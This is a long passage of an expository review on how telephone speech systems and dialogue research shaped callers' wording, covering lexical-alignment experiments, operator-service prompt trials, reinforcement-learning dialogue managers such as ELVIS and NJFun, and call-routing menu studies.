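Zoltan-Ford and Brennan mostly studied requests that people made to a system, but telephone callers spend much of their time answering questions. Gustafson, Larsson and colleagues studied such answers in *How Do System Questions Influence Lexical Choices in User Answers?* (1997). They began with recordings of people using Waxholm, a Swedish system that gave information about boats in the Stockholm archipelago, while a hidden person did the recognizer's work.

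The researchers looked at 503 answers to questions containing "åka", a Swedish verb meaning to go or travel. Sixty percent were fragments such as "from Stockholm", and another 37 percent were full sentences that reused words from the question. Only one answer replaced "åka" with its synonym "resa". But people preferred "åka" anyway, which weakens this as evidence of copying. When users opened a dialogue with their own question, 64 of them used "åka" and one used "resa".

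To separate copying from preference, the researchers simulated a similar telephone service and put "resa" into some of its questions. The nine participants used "resa" in 35 percent of their answers to those questions and "åka" in 19 percent. The numbers are small, but "resa" became more common than "åka" when the question contained it, whereas users of the earlier system had usually said "åka" and almost never "resa".

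In a larger experiment, 26 people answered spoken questions about their vacations, and some of the questions used deliberately unusual verbs. Of the 771 answers, 51 percent reused the question's wording, and only 4 percent could have reused it but did not. Most of the others were fragments or variations on yes and no. Only half of the participants noticed that they were reusing the system's vocabulary. Most of those who reused it said this was the easiest way to produce an answer that the system would understand.

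The 51 percent probably overstates how much copying a telephone service would get. The experimenters had told people to answer in complete sentences because the recognizer handled them better, and rearranging the question is the easiest way to form one. Participants found it hard to answer this way, and three of them mostly gave fragments anyway. In a telephone service, a fragment such as "From Stockholm" is often the better answer, because it contains everything the system needs and has fewer words for the recognizer to get wrong.

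Gustafson and colleagues wanted to use the result to improve the recognizer. Because callers were likely to repeat words from the last question, the system could temporarily raise the probability of those words in its language model. This would make the repeated words easier to recognize, and callers could still use different words at a somewhat greater risk of error. The method is gentler than rejecting other phrasings and requires no extra effort from the caller.

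### Whether people copy more from a simple computer

Some of Zoltan-Ford's participants said they used the program's words because they were afraid the program would not work otherwise. If that is a common reason for copying, people should copy more from a computer they think is limited. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) tested this in five experiments, reported in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*. Each participant and a partner took turns naming pictures and picking out the picture the other had named. Participants believed the partner was either a person or a computer, but the replies always followed a script. In both speech and typing, people tended to repeat the partner's words. They did so more with a supposed computer than with a supposed person, and more when the researchers presented the computer as less capable.

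The group's earlier typed experiments show how strong the effect can be. In one of them, participants named an object twice, using an ordinary name such as "bench", and each time saw their partner pick the right picture, which showed that the partner understood the word. The partner then called the same object a "seat". On their next turn, participants switched to "seat" 67 percent of the time if they thought the partner was a computer and 15 percent of the time if they thought it was a person.

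In another experiment, every participant was told that the partner was a computer, and only the start-up screen differed. One version was labeled "Basic" and showed a 1987 copyright date and an invented magazine review that praised its low price. The other was labeled "Advanced" and showed a review that praised its impressive features. The programs behaved identically and made no errors, but people copied the "Basic" program's phrasing more. Callers could therefore copy a telephone system's phrasing less if it had an impressive introduction than if it seemed simple, even if the recognizer was the same.

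That conclusion may not apply to voices, since *Let's Talk about Dialogue* found that people copied robotic and humanlike voices equally. But spoken versions of the Edinburgh experiments found that beliefs did have an effect, so it is unclear from this research whether callers would copy a telephone system more if a designer made it sound less capable.

People's expectations of computers have also changed. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) examined real conversations with two older ChatGPT models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For a set of common nouns, users were on average 14 percentage points more likely than usual to use a noun if ChatGPT had just used it. In two collections of conversations between people, the increase was 10 to 13 points. On this measure, the extra copying that Branigan and colleagues found with computers had largely disappeared, though the measure compares separate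 collections of conversations, not people in a controlled experiment. ChatGPT was 44 points more likely to use a noun if the user had just used it, about three times the increase for users.

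## Telephone company trials of one-word answers

A person who answers a collect call hasn't chosen to use a speech system and has only a few seconds to learn what to say, so the first mass services asked people to say very little. Bell Northern Research (BNR), a Canadian telephone laboratory, began installing its Automated Alternate Billing Service at local telephone companies in the United States in 1989. *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (Wilpon, 1994) gives the prompt that followed the announcement of the call: "Please say yes to accept the charges or no to refuse the charges." The system could recognize "yes," "no," and several synonyms.

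Murphy, Bielby and colleagues reported in *Automation of alternate billed calls using speech recognition* (1991) that collect calls, calling-card calls and calls billed to a third number made up close to half of the toll and operator-assistance traffic in North America. AT&T's system, Voice Recognition Call Processing, automated both the caller's side and the recipient's side of the exchange. The Christian Science Monitor described the steps in *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology* in May 1992. The caller dialed 0 and the number, and a computer asked what type of call it was. If the caller said "collect", the computer asked for the caller's name, dialed the number, played the name to whoever answered and asked whether they would accept the call. AT&T expected to need 3,000 to 6,000 fewer of its 18,000 operators by 1994.

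### Why "yes, I will" could defeat a recognizer

Engineers had designed many early recognizers for isolated words. The design relied on each recording containing one word from the vocabulary and otherwise only silence, so the recognizer compared the caller's whole answer with its stored pattern for each word. Most of the sound in "yes, I will" is not part of "yes", so the recognizer might reject the answer or score "no" as about as good a match as "yes".

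In a large trial in Hayward, California, AT&T learned how often customers added words to a command. Lee, Rabiner and Wilpon report the results in *Speech recognition employing key word modeling and non-key word modeling*, a patent that AT&T first filed in 1989. The system asked customers to say one of five commands, such as "collect" or "operator", and nothing else. Eighty-two percent said a command, but only 65 percent said it by itself, while the other 17 percent put it inside a longer answer, such as "Um? Gee, ok I'd like to place a calling-card call". Customers found it even harder to pause between words. *User Interfaces for Voice Applications* cites a trial in which only 37 percent left suitable pauses between the digits of a number.

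The patent's remedy was word spotting. The recognizer has a statistical model of each command and a "sink" model, which engineers train on a large pool of extra speech and background noise. It looks for the sequence of models that best fits the whole recording, allowing any amount of sink material before or after a command. In "I want to make a collect call please", the sink model accounts for everything except "collect". One sink model worked almost as well as several, and engineers could train it without marking where the extra words began and ended.

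At Hayward, word spotting could have raised the share of usable answers from 65 percent to at most 82 percent, because the other 18 percent of customers did not say a command.

Word spotting could also detect a word the caller had not meant. In the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators* (1992), the consultant Lauren Weinstein predicted that AT&T's system would hang up on someone who answered "I don't know" instead of "no". "Know" and "no" sound the same, so a word spotter could easily treat the answer as a refusal. AT&T's safeguard was to bring in an operator if the caller said "operator" or something the computer did not understand, but this would not help if the computer recognized "know" as "no".

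### The same question from an operator and a recording

NYNEX, the telephone company for New York and New England, tested how far a prompt could shorten people's answers. Spitz's *Collection and Analysis of Data from Real Users* (1991) reported on three trials with about 34,000 recorded answers. Equipment attached to an operator's workstation played a prompt and recorded the reply, and customers did not know they were part of an experiment.

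In one trial, customers who had just looked up a number could have it dialed for an extra charge. The table covers only those who said yes in some form. Spitz gives the figures for longer answers and synonyms, and subtracting these from the total leaves the share who said only "yes".

| Who asked, and how | "Yes" alone | "Yes, please" | "Sure" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 9% | 22% | 16% | 53% |
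| Recording of the operator's question | 48% | 16% | 10% | 26% |
| Recording that asked for "yes" or "no" | 85% | 3% | 0% | 12% |
| Recording that asked for "yes" or a hang-up | 92% | 1% | 0% | 7% |

Playing the operator's question as a recording raised the share of plain answers by 39 percentage points, and asking for "yes" or "no" added another 37. Customers evidently noticed at once that they were talking to a machine and shortened their answers without being told to. Spitz points out that engineers who judged a service by listening to operators' calls would therefore have underestimated how many calls a machine could handle.

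Bellcore, a research company that served the regional telephone companies, found a similar effect for collect calls. Kamm reports that 54.5 percent of people answered with only "yes" or "no" when asked whether they would accept the call, compared with 80.8 percent when told to say "yes" if they would and "no" otherwise. With either prompt, about 10 percent gave answers such as "She's not here". A clearer instruction made little difference to these people because they had understood the question but could not yet answer it.

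In another NYNEX trial, customers whose calls had not gone through had to say the number they had dialed. When a greeting first told them the service was automated, 19.2 percent said something other than digits, compared with 4.9 percent when the system asked for the number immediately. Spitz had expected the opposite and concluded that "brevity is best". However, a wordier request for the number did not make answers worse, so length alone does not explain the result. The greeting may have made the exchange feel more like a conversation.

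The third trial used directory assistance, where operators usually asked "What city, please?" One recorded prompt used the same words, and three others encouraged customers to say only the name of a city. Spitz describes the differences in wording as superficially minor, but the share of customers who said only a city name was 15 percent with one prompt and 64 percent with another.

Many of the other customers named a city but added something, as in "Boston, please". Depending on the prompt, 14 to 23 percent of customers did not reply and 3 to 23 percent replied without naming a city. The share who put the city in a longer answer was therefore at most 19 percent with the better prompt and at least 39 percent with the worse one. A good prompt meant that fewer answers needed word spotting. It also made word spotting easier, because the prompts that produced the most isolated names also produced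 more answers with only about one extra word.

### Volunteers and paying customers

Developers usually trained and tested recognizers on recordings of volunteers, who were easier to recruit than customers and more willing to follow instructions. To find out how much this mattered, Spitz and her colleagues had more than 400 people in New England phone a laboratory and say city names when prompted. They compared these recordings with the ones from directory assistance, using 15 city names.

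| Training recordings | Accuracy on volunteers | Accuracy on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 95.9% | 52.0% |
| Customers | 91.1% | 87.7% |

The test that produced the 52 percent accuracy included only customers who had said the name of a city and nothing else, so the errors did not come from customers ignoring the prompt. Most came from the way the recognizer handled silence. Volunteers knew they had little time before the next prompt, and the researchers had also trimmed their recordings, so the recognizer had not learned to deal with the varying pauses before customers spoke. When the researchers replaced only its models of silence with models trained on customers, accuracy rose from 52 to 82 percent.

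In a Spanish trial of a telephone news service, accuracy with the public was also well below the laboratory figure, but for a different reason. Poza, de la Torre and colleagues (1991), in *An approach to automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech using parametric models*, attributed the gap mainly to human factors, such as callers speaking fluently when the system had asked for isolated words. They responded by changing the recognizer to handle connected speech.

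### Callers who said nothing

NYNEX's researchers came to treat silence and unsuitable wording as separate problems. In *User participation and compliance in speech automated telecommunications applications*, Basson, Springer and colleagues (1996) looked for prompts that would improve both participation (whether callers speak to the system at all) and compliance (whether they speak as asked).

NYNEX put a service called VOIS into regular use for calls that had not gone through. In *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions*, Yashchin and Ortel (1991) examined 1,636 recordings of customers whom VOIS had asked for the number they had dialed. Thirty-two percent contained no speech, 14 percent contained extra words, and 54 percent contained only digits. Participation was therefore 68 percent, and compliance among those who spoke was 79 percent. A company needs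 both measures because compliance leaves out the customers who said nothing, and here they outnumbered those who added extra words.

Even when customers said only the digits, VOIS got the whole number right in just 49 percent of the recordings. NYNEX therefore accepted a result only if it had seven digits, began with a valid exchange code and passed a confidence threshold. Only 282 recordings met all three conditions, and 91.5 percent of those results were correct. The checks caught most mistakes, but only about 16 percent of the recordings were both accepted and correctly recognized. A better prompt could have reduced the silence and extra words, but more than half of the digits-only answers would still have needed a better recognizer.

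Basson and colleagues reviewed Wizard of Oz trials in which NYNEX tested four possible services before automating the speech recognition. Two involved directory assistance, one was a banking service called Money Talks, and one was a customer calling center called PREVIU. At the calling center, participation was 30 percent higher with speech than with Touch-Tone keys. In banking, speech did not increase participation and had no other advantage over the keypad.

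The participants in the banking trial were callers to an existing financial information service. Springer, Basson and colleagues (1995), in *The money talks interactive speech technology assessment*, report that 85.5 percent of those who engaged with the speech systems at all completed at least one service. That figure excludes callers who never engaged. If 70 of every 100 callers had engaged, for example, about 60 of the 100 would have completed a service.

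Callers' willingness to speak seems to depend on the service. Fay (1994), in *User acceptance of automatic speech recognition in telephone services*, had people try simulated versions of two services with both speech and Touch-Tone input. They preferred Touch-Tone for registering for college courses and speech for disconnecting a telephone. Even with an excellent prompt, then, callers might prefer a keypad for some services.

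### Rewording the prompt or improving the recognizer

By a rough calculation from the directory assistance figures, changing the prompt helps more than training the recognizer on customers, and it needs only another recording. With the worse prompt, 15 percent of customers gave only a city name. The recognizer trained on volunteers would have got 52 percent of those right, or about 8 of every 100 customers. Training it on customers would have raised that number to 13, changing the prompt to 33, and doing both to 56. All these totals are too high, because a real service would have to recognize far more than 15 cities.

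The companies mostly told callers what to say but also allowed for other responses. BNR told people to say "yes" or "no" and also accepted some synonyms. AT&T told callers which commands to use and added word spotting to pick out those commands when callers said more. Wilpon, who had helped invent AT&T's method, called it "grossly naive" to assume that hundreds of millions of potential users would say only the permitted words.

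Accepting longer answers also made commercial sense. Automating operator services was worth well over $100 million a year, and Wilpon acknowledged that the benefit generally went to the company rather than the caller. People who had previously spoken to an operator might have little patience with a machine that made them repeat themselves. In AT&T's field tests, at least 80 percent of customers rated the system good or excellent, though they could still reach an operator by asking for one.

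BNR and AT&T each automated about 95 percent of the calls they considered suitable for speech recognition. BNR's service only had to tell acceptance from refusal, while AT&T's also had to identify the type of call, so the equal figures are not evidence that word spotting was unnecessary. Word spotting could have helped up to 17 percent of callers at Hayward, but in the banking trial Springer and colleagues found that it increased service completion by only about 3 percent. They also found that simple keywords seemed to work better than natural language, which gave a telephone company little reason to pay for a more flexible system.

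In 1996, NYNEX announced a directory assistance system that used callers' short answers without a speech recognizer. Recorded prompts asked for the city and then the name of the person or business, and an operator heard the recorded answers before searching for the number. NYNEX expected to save about two seconds of operator time per call, or about 1,500 hours a day across 2.7 million daily requests.

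Designers also changed the timing of prompts. Kamm describes an early collect-call service whose customers kept answering during a brief pause in the middle of the prompt, before the system was listening. The designers shortened the pause, and people became much more likely to wait. Later recognizers could listen while a prompt was playing, a feature called barge-in, so a pause became useful. Avaya's *Yes/no questions with barge-in (WholeWord speech recognition)* (2002) advised designers to ask "Is this correct?", wait a second and a half, and only then add "Please say 'yes' or 'no'." Callers who gave either answer during the pause never heard the instruction.

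## Research systems that learned when to ask narrow questions

A caller asking about trains has to give several pieces of information, and the designer must decide how much freedom to allow for each one. In the 1990s, researchers compared strict and free versions of whole conversations. A group at AT&T then had a program decide how much freedom to give callers, using records of earlier calls.

### Two train-timetable systems

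In *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System*, Danieli and Gerbino (1995) compared two dialogue managers at CSELT, a telecommunications laboratory in Turin. A dialogue manager is the part of a system that decides what to say next. Both versions of the system gave Italian train times by telephone, used the same recognizer and opened with "Which information do you need?"

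The strict and freer versions differed in what they did with the caller's answer. In one sample call, the recognizer returned "Trento" when the caller had said "Torino". The strict version asked whether the caller wanted to go from Trento to Milan, "Yes or No?", and then checked each city separately. In another call, the recognizer returned "Merano" for "Milano", and the freer version asked what time the caller wanted to leave Merano. The caller had to notice the mistake and correct it in a full sentence, which is harder to recognize than "no".

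Twenty people who had never used a computerized telephone service tried both versions, as did 15 members of CSELT's staff.

| Callers | Version | Successful calls | Average turns | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Strict | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s |
| Newcomers | Freer | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s |
| Staff | Strict | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s |
| Staff | Freer | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s |

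The recognizer's word accuracy was only 52 percent with the newcomers and 60 percent with the staff, so there were many mistakes to catch. For newcomers, most of the freer version's speed advantage disappears once failed calls are counted. Dividing the average time by the success rate gives about six and a half minutes of calling per success with the freer version and six and three-quarters with the strict one. Staff did save time with the freer version, even allowing for its failures.

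The versions also differed in ways unrelated to how they asked questions. The strict version could answer questions about fares and services, which made its calls longer. It also kept trying after repeated errors, while the freer version told callers to contact a human operator. Some of the strict version's higher success rate may therefore have come from continuing after errors.

### Email by telephone

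AT&T's ELVIS read people their email over the telephone. *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* (Walker, Hindle and colleagues, 1997) describes two versions with the same functions. In the system-initiative version, ELVIS told callers they could say "Read" or "Summarize", and a caller who wanted a message from Kim reached it through one-word answers, such as "Read", "Sender" and "Kim". In the mixed-initiative version, ELVIS said only "I've got your mail", and the caller could ask for Kim's messages in one sentence. The recognizer in this version had to accept most requests at any time.

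Six people used each version of ELVIS for three calls. The recognition score, which measured how much of the callers' meaning ELVIS had understood, averaged 0.90 under system initiative and 0.72 under mixed initiative. Callers spoke 21.9 times per call under system initiative and 15.3 times under mixed initiative. The versions did not differ significantly in task success, overall satisfaction or time, partly because fetching the mail took up most of the time in both.

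Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, collected a larger set of 219 calls from 73 people, with these averages:

| Measure | System initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Callers reporting that they completed the task | 87% | 80% |
| Times the caller spoke | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| Length of call | 339 s | 296 s |
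| Satisfaction, out of 40 | 28.9 | 25.0 |

Callers gave the slower version higher ratings, probably because they disliked being misunderstood more than answering extra questions. When Walker and colleagues analyzed the 1997 calls with PARADISE, the method for predicting satisfaction from measurements of a call, recognition had about twice the weight of the number of turns. Callers also thought the mixed-initiative version was slower, although its calls took no longer. Walker and colleagues suggest that the short questions kept people busy, so they noticed the wait less.

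Another reason is that newcomers did not know what they could say. On a five-point scale, mixed-initiative callers rated their knowledge of what to say at 2.33 after the first call and 3.67 after the third. Their recognition score rose from 0.69 to 0.80 over the same calls. The mixed-initiative version therefore also seems to have changed how people spoke, but callers had to learn what to say from experience, help messages and the suggestions ELVIS made when they fell silent. System-initiative callers began with a recognition score of 0.95 because the system's questions made it clear what to say.

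### Learning from callers' satisfaction

Walker used the larger set of calls to train ELVIS to choose its own strategy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to choose those that lead to a higher score, called the reward. ELVIS chose at random between system and mixed initiative near the start of each call and kept to that choice. It also tried different ways of reading and summarizing messages. The reward was the caller's satisfaction as predicted by PARADISE, and recognition had the largest weight in the prediction.

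The learner chose system initiative. Walker says this strategy "guides the user into saying things" the system is more likely to understand, although she acknowledges callers might find it tedious. Six new callers then tried a version that used the learned choices. Their satisfaction averaged 31.7, compared with 27.5 for all the training calls.

Narrow questions may not explain that improvement. The new callers' recognition score was 0.81, almost the same as the training average of 0.82, and their calls were longer. The learned version also had a fixed way of reading and summarizing messages. Six people are also too few to rule out a difference between the groups.

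The choice of reward also mattered. Walker notes that a reward based on task completion would have shown no difference between the strategies, because people could complete the tasks with any version of ELVIS. The system learned to ask narrow questions because it was rewarded for user satisfaction, which depended heavily on recognition.

### Callers who could change the strategy

TOOT, another AT&T system, gave train schedules. Litman and Pan (1999), in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, had 20 newcomers make four calls each. Half started with a strict version that asked for one item at a time and confirmed each answer. The other half started with a free version that asked "How may I help you?", let callers ignore its questions and did not confirm individual items. In each half, five people could say "change strategy" at any time and five could not.

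Among callers who could not switch, recognition scores averaged 88 percent with the strict version and 58 percent with the free one. The strict version's callers also rated the idea of using TOOT regularly higher, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 1.7. The versions differed in both their questions and their confirmations, so the effect of each can't be determined from these figures.

All five people who started with the free version and could switch did so at least once, and together they switched in 11 of their 20 calls. Their average recognition score was 76 percent, and their rating for regular use was 3.8. One caller asked for a train from Baltimore to Chicago on Saturday at 8 a.m., but TOOT offered to look for trains to Washington on Tuesday at 11:45. After the caller switched to system initiative, TOOT asked for the destination, departure city, day and time separately, and recognized each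 answer correctly.

Across both starting versions, callers completed 80 percent of tasks when they could switch and 55 percent when they could not. The instructions recommended system initiative to anyone who didn't know what to say, so callers did not work out entirely by themselves that it could help. But they could decide whether they needed it, and those who started with the strict version made changes in only 6 of their 20 calls.

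Litman and Pan (2000), in *Predicting and Adapting to Poor Speech Recognition in a Spoken Dialogue System*, describe a later version of TOOT that predicted when a caller was having recognition problems and changed its strategy automatically. *Predicting and Adapting to Problematic Dialogues* (2000) reports that this significantly increased task success.

### The choices open to NJFun

ELVIS chose who would lead the conversation only once per call. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a system that could choose again at each step. It helped callers find things to do in New Jersey, such as visiting a winery or a zoo. To search its database, it needed an activity, a town and a time of day.

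NJFun could combine an open or directed prompt with a wide or narrow grammar. A narrow grammar covered only the item in the question, while a wide one also covered the other items a caller might mention.

| Prompt | Narrow grammar | Wide grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Not used | User initiative |
| Directed | System initiative | Mixed initiative |

The researchers ruled out pairing an open prompt with a narrow grammar because it would invite answers that the recognizer could not accept. NJFun could also choose whether to confirm an item after the caller gave it.

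NJFun based these choices on a short description of the call so far, called a state. The researchers defined the state by seven features, including which item NJFun was working on, how many times it had asked for that item and how confident the recognizer was. A full transcript would have been useless for learning because almost no two calls would match. The features gave 62 possible states, and NJFun had two possible actions in 42 of them. A policy sets one action for each state, so there were 2^42, or more than four trillion, possible policies.

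### How the program learned

Fifty-four AT&T employees each received six tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning, and made 311 training calls in total. NJFun made its choices at random during these calls. After each call, it received a reward of 1 if it had searched for exactly the activity, town and time in the task, and −1 otherwise. Searching for wineries open in the morning anywhere in New Jersey would have earned −1 because the town was missing.

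The program then estimated, for each state and action, how often each possible next state had followed. It used these estimates to calculate the value of an action:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here, Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and making the best choices afterward. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, which was zero until the end of the call. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. The program repeated the calculation until the values stopped changing much, then chose the action with the highest value in each state.

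As a made-up example, suppose that NJFun has failed to get the activity and has to ask again. A narrow question gets the activity 80 percent of the time and a wider one 60 percent. Calls that continue without the activity have a value of −0.6. Calls that continue with it have a value of 0.4 after the narrow question and 0.5 after the wider one, because some callers will have mentioned the town too.

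- **Narrow question:** 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.20
- **Wider question:** 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0.06

The program would choose the narrow question, even though a successful answer to the wider one is worth more.

### From an open question to a narrow one

The learned policy began with "How may I help you?" and a wide grammar. If NJFun did not get an activity from the answer, the call moved to this state:

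| Feature | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 1 | NJFun has greeted the caller |
| Item | 1 | It is working on the activity |
| Confidence | 0 | Confidence is at its lowest level |
| Answer obtained | 0 | It does not have an activity |
| Attempts | 1 | It has asked once |
| Grammar | 0 | It last used the wide grammar |
| History | 0 | There is no earlier item to judge |

The policy then chose system initiative, so NJFun listed nine kinds of activity, asked the caller to "say an activity name from this list" and switched to the narrow grammar. It could instead have asked for the activity, mentioned that the caller could also give the town and time, and kept the wide grammar.

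When the system asked for the town a second time, the policy generally used mixed initiative. It confirmed answers mainly when the recognizer's confidence was low. In *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management*, Litman, Kearns and colleagues (2000) wrote that they "would not have predicted" how the policy varied its follow-up questions.

However, NJFun had no open prompts for second attempts, so every policy that began with an open question would have switched to a directed one after a failure, regardless of what the system learned. The system did learn to start with the open question and, when asking for the activity again, to use the narrower of two directed prompts.

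Callers did not always follow a directed prompt. In one training call, NJFun asked for the name of an activity, and the caller replied, "I would like to visit a historic site in Stanhope this morning." The recognizer got the activity wrong, returning a string that included "zoo". After NJFun listed the activities, the caller still answered in a full sentence, but the recognizer got the activity right. NJFun never got the town, and the caller rated the call "bad".

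### Results before and after learning

Another 21 employees made 124 calls to a version that used the learned policy.

| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed exactly | 52% | 64% |
| Accuracy of the three items, out of 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 |
| Caller knew what to say, out of 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 |
| Caller would use NJFun regularly, out of 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 |

The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant, but the increase in completed tasks narrowly missed the usual threshold, with a p-value of 0.059. NJFun became better at finding what callers had asked for, though none of their ratings changed significantly.

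The gains came in the last four tasks, where completion rose from 46 to 69 percent. In the first two tasks it fell from 66 to 55 percent, but not significantly. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suited people with some experience of the system. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so differences between the tasks could also explain the result. If experience is the reason, the policy would be a poor choice for a public service with many first-time callers.

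Random choices are also an easy standard to beat. To compare the learned policy with fixed ones, the researchers looked for training calls in which the random choices happened to match each policy. *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) reports an average reward of 0.67 for the learned policy, 0.27 for user initiative with confirmation and −0.6 for system initiative with confirmation. Asking narrow questions throughout appeared to work badly, though only five calls matched that policy.

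The 0.67 was too high, probably because the program had chosen the policy for its results in those same training calls. In the test calls, the average reward was 0.27, the same as the estimate for user initiative with confirmation. Although that estimate came from only 11 calls, there is little evidence that the learned policy was better than starting with open questions and confirming the answers.

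### Rewarding results, with callers' speech as one of the means

The reward depended only on whether NJFun searched for the right things, and the seven features did not record callers' words. But one available action was to ask a question that encouraged callers to say less. If that action led to more completed tasks, the program would learn to use it, even though nobody had given it the goal of changing how people spoke.

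The experiment does not show how much callers' speech changed. The narrow option changed both the prompt and the grammar, and a narrow grammar could improve recognition even if callers spoke exactly as before. Singh and colleagues did not compare the wording of answers to the two kinds of prompt. The learner could not separate these effects either, because its estimates combined the caller's response with the recognizer's performance.

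The researchers wrote that a restrictive question worked by "constraining the user", and they discussed this as one side of an unsettled debate about what made a system perform well, not as a problem. The difficulties they listed included keeping the number of states small, explaining the flat ratings and choosing a reward. Their main precaution for callers was to ensure that even the random choices produced a sensible conversation in which callers could complete the task. They also wrote every prompt themselves, so the program could choose when to restrict callers but could not produce new ways of doing it.

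## Open questions, menus and example phrases in commercial call routing

NJFun's callers were AT&T employees with a set task and some idea of what the system was for. Someone who phones a company's customer service number may want to query a bill, report a fault or cancel an account, and a different group of agents may handle each request. Call routing directs callers to the right group, or to an automated service that can handle their request.

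Companies had long used keypad menus to route calls. Suhm (2002) observes in *Design Techniques to Increase Robustness of Telephone Speech User Interfaces* that as menus became more complex, callers used them less and made more wrong choices. A spoken menu replaces the keys with words, but callers still have to decide which option fits. Speech Technology's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing*, also by Suhm, gives the example of customers who want to disconnect their service because they can no longer afford it. Some will choose "moving" and others will choose "other". A misrouted call typically wastes one to three minutes, because the first agent has to work out that it belongs elsewhere, and the caller then waits on hold and explains the problem again.

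When a phone system asks callers an open question, software has to sort the calls. Suhm worked for BBN Technologies, which sold such software, but recommended it mainly for call centers that took millions of calls a year, because it cost more to license and set up than a spoken menu.

### Why a router may need a whole sentence

*System And Method For Optimizing Prompts For Speech-enabled Applications* (Knott, Bushey and Martin, 2006), a patent application from the telephone company SBC, describes a router that looks for an action and an object in each answer. For example, it interprets "pay" together with "bill", "account" or "invoice" as a request to pay a bill. The first three answers below are examples from the application.

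| Caller's answer | Action | Object |
|---|---|---|
| "How much do I owe on my bill?" | Inquire | Bill |
| "I have a problem with a charge on my bill" | Fix or repair | Bill |
| "Where can I go to pay my phone bill?" | Where | Payment |
| "Bill" | Missing | Bill |

A one-word answer was ideal for a collect-call service, but in call routing "bill" is a poor answer because any of the other three callers might have given it. The router then has to ask what the caller wants to do about the bill, which occupies a telephone line for longer and, according to Knott and colleagues, makes customers less satisfied.

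A sentence can also be easier to recognize than a single word, because the language model can use the surrounding words to help identify one like "bill". If the recognizer gets one word wrong, the rest may still be enough to route the call. But Suhm warns that long, rambling answers are hard to recognize and classify, so the best answer is probably one plain sentence saying what the caller wants.

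Suhm's Speech Technology article reports that few callers answer open questions in much detail, and many answers are as vague as "I have a question about my bill". The article describes a router that had to distinguish more than 40 reasons for calling. It classified nearly all of the ten most common reasons correctly at least half the time, but its accuracy on rare ones could be very low.

### Customers and employees

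*Two Studies of Open vs. Directed Dialog Strategies in Spoken Dialog Systems* (Witt and Williams, 2003) compared menus and open questions using live calls diverted from existing lines. Witt and Williams worked for Edify, which developed telephone speech systems. They counted a caller's first answer as routable if it contained enough information to send the call to the right place.

In study A, customers phoned the technical support line of a large consumer electronics company, where a hidden person did the recognizer's work. Some heard a menu of four options: tech support, repairs, product information and store locations. Others heard an open prompt made up of the question "What can I help you with?", a pause of two and a half seconds, and the same four options. Callers could interrupt at any time.

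The researchers also varied the opening. Every caller heard a welcome. Some also heard a short identifying sound, and others heard that sound and a message in which "Justin" introduced himself as a virtual assistant and said the service had recently changed.

| Opening | Question | Calls | Routable | Silent | Confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome only | Menu | 250 | 47% | 45% | 3% |
| Welcome only | Open | 60 | 31% | 39% | 25% |
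| Welcome and sound | Menu | 196 | 54% | 38% | 4% |
| Welcome and sound | Open | 53 | 36% | 14% | 36% |
| Welcome, sound and message | Menu | 131 | 67% | 29% | 2% |
| Welcome, sound and message | Open | 44 | 46% | 22% | 18% |

The menu did better with all three openings, by 16 to 21 percentage points. The open-question groups were small, so each of their percentages could be off by 12 to 15 points. But by a rough calculation each gap is more than twice its standard error, and all three are in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

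More callers spoke after the open question than after the menu, but at most 60 percent of those who spoke gave a routable answer, compared with at least 85 percent for the menu. In NYNEX's terms, the open question raised participation but lowered compliance.

"Confused" callers said things such as "Hello?" The pause may have caused some of this by making callers wonder whether anyone was still there. Other callers named a product without saying what they wanted. Witt and Williams suspected that "What can I help you with?" had encouraged this and that "How can I help you?" might not have. Counting these product-only answers as routable narrows the gap but does not close it.

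With the menu, the longest opening raised routable answers from 47 to 67 percent, about as large an effect as the choice of question. A greeting had the opposite effect in Spitz's NYNEX trial, but customers there only had to repeat a number they had just dialed. Callers to the support line had to choose an option, and may have benefited from a few more seconds to realize that a machine had answered.

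In study B, employees of a large American telecommunications company phoned its human resources line about matters such as passwords and benefits. A real system played the prompts, and a person listened to the answers and judged whether the calls could be routed from them. The researchers tested a menu and two open prompts, "what would you like to do?" and "please tell me the reason for your call". They combined each open prompt with two examples, "I need to reset my web password" and "I'd like to talk to someone about savings plans". The examples came either before the prompt or after it, where callers heard them only if they hesitated for more than two seconds.

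All five versions produced routable answers 67 to 73 percent of the time. With 161 to 180 calls in each group, those differences are too small to rank the prompts. The menu was in the middle, at 71 percent. With every version, most failures were silence.

Study B's greeting introduced "Jeanine" and said the system used speech recognition, so the fairest comparison is with study A's longest opening. In those conditions, the menu did almost equally well with customers and employees, at 67 and 71 percent. The open question produced only 46 percent with customers, compared with 67 to 73 percent with employees. Williams and Witt (2004), in *A Comparison of Dialog Strategies for Call Routing*, report the same pattern across two domains, probably using some of the same calls. An employee who wants to reset a web password already knows what to call the task, while a customer with a broken stereo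 may not know whether to ask for repairs or tech support.

### A second question after the first one fails

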